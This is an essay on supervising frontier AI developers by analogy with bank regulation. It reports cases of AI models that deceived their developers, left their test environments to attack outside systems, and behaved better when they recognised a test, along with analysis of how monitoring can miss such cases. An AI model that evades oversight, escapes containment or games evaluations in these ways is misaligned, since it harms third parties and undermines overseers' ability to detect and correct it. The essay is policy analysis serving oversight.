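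The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees who report safety violations get extra protection. The office also receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Brookings describes the approach as structured transparency, meant to build evidence for later regulation.

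New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but incident reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That department regulates the state's banks and insurers and investigated the Apple Card. It has broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a financial regulator may decide how detailed the documents must be. According to AI Law Wiki, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the original bill proposed. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales.

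The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Most developers follow a voluntary code of practice, which has them send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

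| Document | Who receives it | Closest counterpart at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for catastrophic risk (California, New York) | The public | Model risk policy |
| Transparency report on a new model (California, New York) | The public | Summary of a validation report |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Risk report to the supervisor |
| Critical safety incident report (California, New York) | Office of Emergency Services, or New York's new office | Record of an operational loss |
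| Safety framework and model report (EU) | AI Office | File that a bank submits when it asks to use a credit model for capital |

Unlike the European rules on credit models, none of these AI laws requires permission before use. A developer can release a model first, although the Commission can restrict it afterwards.

Incident reports come closest to recording outcomes, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Under the RAISE Act, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's definition is similar. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone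 might therefore not count as an incident.

Federal law could still override the state rules. Skadden notes that Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That December, President Trump issued an executive order seeking to take control of AI regulation from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and there is no sign that Congress had overridden either law by early December 2026. New York's new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

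### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. It resembles a bank's validation report, except that the developer wrote it. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safeguards against misuse had contained a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed.

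METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

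A bank can similarly have few defaults because the economy is strong, even if its credit model is poor. If AI risk is low because models have limited capabilities, it may not stay low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Other METR staff later saw much more information for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

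The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also gave different impressions of how much research had accelerated. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Both "less than 2" and "about 2" are accurate descriptions of that figure, but only the second would worry a reader.

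Anthropic sets its own thresholds and had updated the one for automated research since its previous report. It may have had good technical reasons for the change, but it has the same freedom as a bank that chooses how many defaults count as a failure.

METR's earlier reviews led to changes in Anthropic's reports, but they do not show whether Anthropic also changed a model or a safeguard as a result. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Both times, METR expected Anthropic to revise the text.

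### A shelved model and agents that left their tests

The best evidence that a test changed a release comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

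A bank's validators are supposed to have this kind of effect, and the delay probably cost OpenAI money. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to deciding otherwise. It also had unusually strong reasons to be careful that month. California's attorney general had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

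The investigation concerned a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs, broke its own internal policies, and told the public that it tested models under strict control. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

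If they are true, the gap between OpenAI's policies and its practice resembles the one at Knight Capital, where staff confirmed that controls existed without asking what would happen if a program malfunctioned. But Knight lost its own money, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

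Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So its documentation was accurate about the models, but nobody had used it to make sure the test environment could contain them.

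Outside scrutiny helped uncover one of the incidents. Anthropic found three in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered the fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts to share with METR in August. Hirtle and colleagues suggested that supervisors' requests for information similarly improve banks' own data.

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

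Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research. The exemption would make sense for a credit scorecard, which harms nobody while its developers are testing it, but an AI agent with hacking skills can do damage before its developer has decided whether to release it.

The main allegation under SB 53 is that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments for its Astra models, including for loss of control, after committing to do so. It comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. A missing assessment doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI might have done the work without publishing it. But loss of control was what had gone wrong in July, so the public had good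 reason to want that assessment.

A law that holds companies to their own commitments also encourages them to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

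### Examiners inside the company

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), by the legal scholar Peter Wills, argues that governments should supervise these developers much as they supervise banks. Officials would have ongoing access to the companies' private information and the discretion to act on it. For example, they could ask why an AI agent had internet access without waiting for a rule on network settings or for the company's next report.

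In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. By mid-October, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), six METR staff had company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. According to its headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

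METR's access has already produced more than its review of the risk report alone could, but the public has seen little of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, and bank examiners also keep their findings confidential. But examiners work for a public authority that can act on what they find, while METR depends more on persuading people who cannot see its evidence.

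Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses these ties and says that it shares a research center with some AI company staff. The objection about authority seems the most serious. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can escalate to formal orders if a bank ignores them.

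Authority to intervene is not enough, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had it and still acted too late. Resident examiners at an AI developer would also need a deadline for acting on serious problems.

They would also need to compare companies. METR made a start with a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participation was voluntary. The European Central Bank's review of credit models had more force because its findings could raise a bank's required capital.

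### Powers to block and penalties for errors

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

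A power to block training would go beyond current state laws. An official outside the company would not face the kind of pressure that JPMorgan's model reviewers did. But the official would need to know what evidence justifies stopping training, and METR's difficulty in judging even current models suggests that the evidence will often be ambiguous.

Controls that block a model's actions inside test environments would be easier to design. Anthropic's risk report distinguishes such controls from monitoring that reviews actions afterwards. The 2026 incidents illustrate the difference, as the Knight and Citigroup cases did in trading. A supervisor could check such a control by asking staff to try to reach the internet from a test environment that is supposed to have no access. This takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to understand the model, although a capable agent might find a route that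 the staff did not try.

Trading rules also suggest a way to penalize errors. For example, a developer with two serious containment failures in a quarter might have to halve the number of agents it runs at once, and one with four might have to stop such tests until outsiders had checked the environment. As with the capital multiplier, the penalty would not depend on how well the company explained the failures.

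A trading loss appears in a bank's accounts whether or not the bank looks for it, but a containment failure may go unnoticed. A fixed penalty would therefore reward developers for searching less. Regulators could reduce this problem by imposing heavier penalties for failures that outsiders discover than for those a company finds and reports promptly, and by having reviewers search a random sample of each company's records.

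In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that these companies set up an internal audit team to assess how they manage risk. The team would report directly to the board and stay independent of senior managers. It could also give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett acknowledges that the team would add friction and that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits.

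The finance cases add little evidence in favor of internal audit, since Silicon Valley Bank also had internal auditors. An audit team that tries to get a signal out of a closed test environment would probably be more useful than one that confirms there is a policy on closed environments.

### Regulatory capture and the case for lighter rules

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it regulates. Large developers already employ safety staff and lawyers, so mandatory testing would cost them relatively little and might keep smaller rivals out. Evidence from British insurance gives this argument some support, because small firms reported setup costs for the FCA's pricing rules nearly as high as large firms did.

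State laws partly avoid this by placing most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei's proposed wait would also constrain whichever company had the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic. A better test of the capture argument is whether the final law would let the government stop the companies that lobbied for it. Calvin thought a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress contained good provisions, but would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

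Some arguments for lighter rules do not depend on anyone's motives. Approval takes time, as some European banks found when they improved their credit models. If a developer had to wait months to replace a flawed model with a safer one, the delay could do harm. Regulators may also write detailed tests for dangers that turn out to be minor and miss the serious ones.

These are good reasons to begin with disclosure and to exempt safety fixes from long reviews, but weaker reasons to let companies decide alone how to contain agents that can hack. Amodei and Sacks disagree partly about how likely a catastrophe is, and the financial record cannot settle that.

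### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks have ordinary losses often enough to test their risk models, but a catastrophe caused by AI may happen once or never. Confirming that a loss occurs only once in a thousand years would take 3,000 years without one. By the same arithmetic, a year without a catastrophe rules out only an average rate above about three a year. METR's March review of Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is useful evidence about common failures but very little evidence about rare ones.

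There are also few frontier developers. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of a serious accident every year, and a new rule cuts this to 5%. Over ten years the expected number of accidents falls from 5 to 2.5. But even with the rule there is about a 10% chance of five or more accidents, so a researcher who saw five could not conclude that the rule had failed. There are also too few developers to match similar ones, as researchers have done with banks.

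Frontier models change faster than reviewers can publish. Anthropic's August report covered models up to July, and METR's reviews of it appeared on October 20 and November 5. On November 9, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR considered it a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. A credit model may stay in use for years, so a review that takes ten months can still improve it. Reviewers of AI developers may do more good by examining what carries over from one model to the next, such as test environments, monitoring and release approval.

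A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, a problem that scorecards don't have. METR warned in its March review that this ability might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. In 10,000 tests it will misbehave about 10 times instead of 100, and the developer will estimate the rate at 0.1%. Running a million tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate. Reviewers can make tests more realistic or examine samples of real use, but they have to do this without knowing how many tests the model recognized.

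Finally, an AI company that loses control of an agent may pay for lawsuits and lose business, but much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. The company would therefore need the close enforcement that Coglianese and Lazer recommended for firms that gain little from their own precautions.

### Measuring near misses

Since regulators cannot wait for catastrophes to test the rules, they could collect data on smaller failures. Some bank data support this. At large US banks, past operational losses predicted future losses much better than open supervisory findings did. But those were mostly ordinary losses, and it is unclear whether minor AI incidents predict major ones.

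| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Containment failures per million agent runs | Whether test environments hold | Depends on the definition and on how hard the company looks |
| Share of deliberately planted violations that monitors catch | Whether monitoring works | Real violations may be harder to spot |
| Time from a failure to its discovery | How long an agent could act unnoticed | Leaves out failures that nobody discovers |
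| Misbehavior in real use compared with the developer's forecast | Whether the risk estimates are accurate | Common, minor misbehavior may have different causes from rare, severe cases |

The first measure depends heavily on its denominator, as Anthropic's figures show. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000. Four incidents in the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched later is less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, despite the additional incident, because most of the added transcripts came from work with little or no chance of reaching the internet. A fair rate would count only runs in which an agent could have caused the harm. OpenAI has published no denominator for its 80 or more losses of control, which may include much milder events than Anthropic's four, so comparing the two totals would be meaningless.

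The second search also shows how hard it is to know what a company missed. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The process found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. But a search that catches about half of all incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so a different kind of incident might have been harder to find.

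Planted violations would give a better estimate of the detection rate. If outsiders hid 200 in a company's records and its monitors caught 170, the estimate would be 85%, give or take about 5 percentage points. The outsiders would have to keep changing the planted violations, or the company could tune its monitors to catch those and little else.

The time to discovery is harder to manipulate when a victim reports the attack. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, after the attack had lasted for days, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Regulators could require every developer to report when each failure happened and when the developer discovered it, including failures that injured nobody and so might not meet the current legal definitions.

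Comparing forecasts with real use is the closest equivalent to a bank's back-testing. Before a release, a developer might predict that its agents will exceed their permissions in 10 of every million tasks. If independent reviewers then checked a random sample of a million tasks and found 30 violations, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the company would have to revise its risk estimate or restrict the model. Reviewers would need automated help to read so many records, and if they used a similar AI model, it might overlook the same problems.
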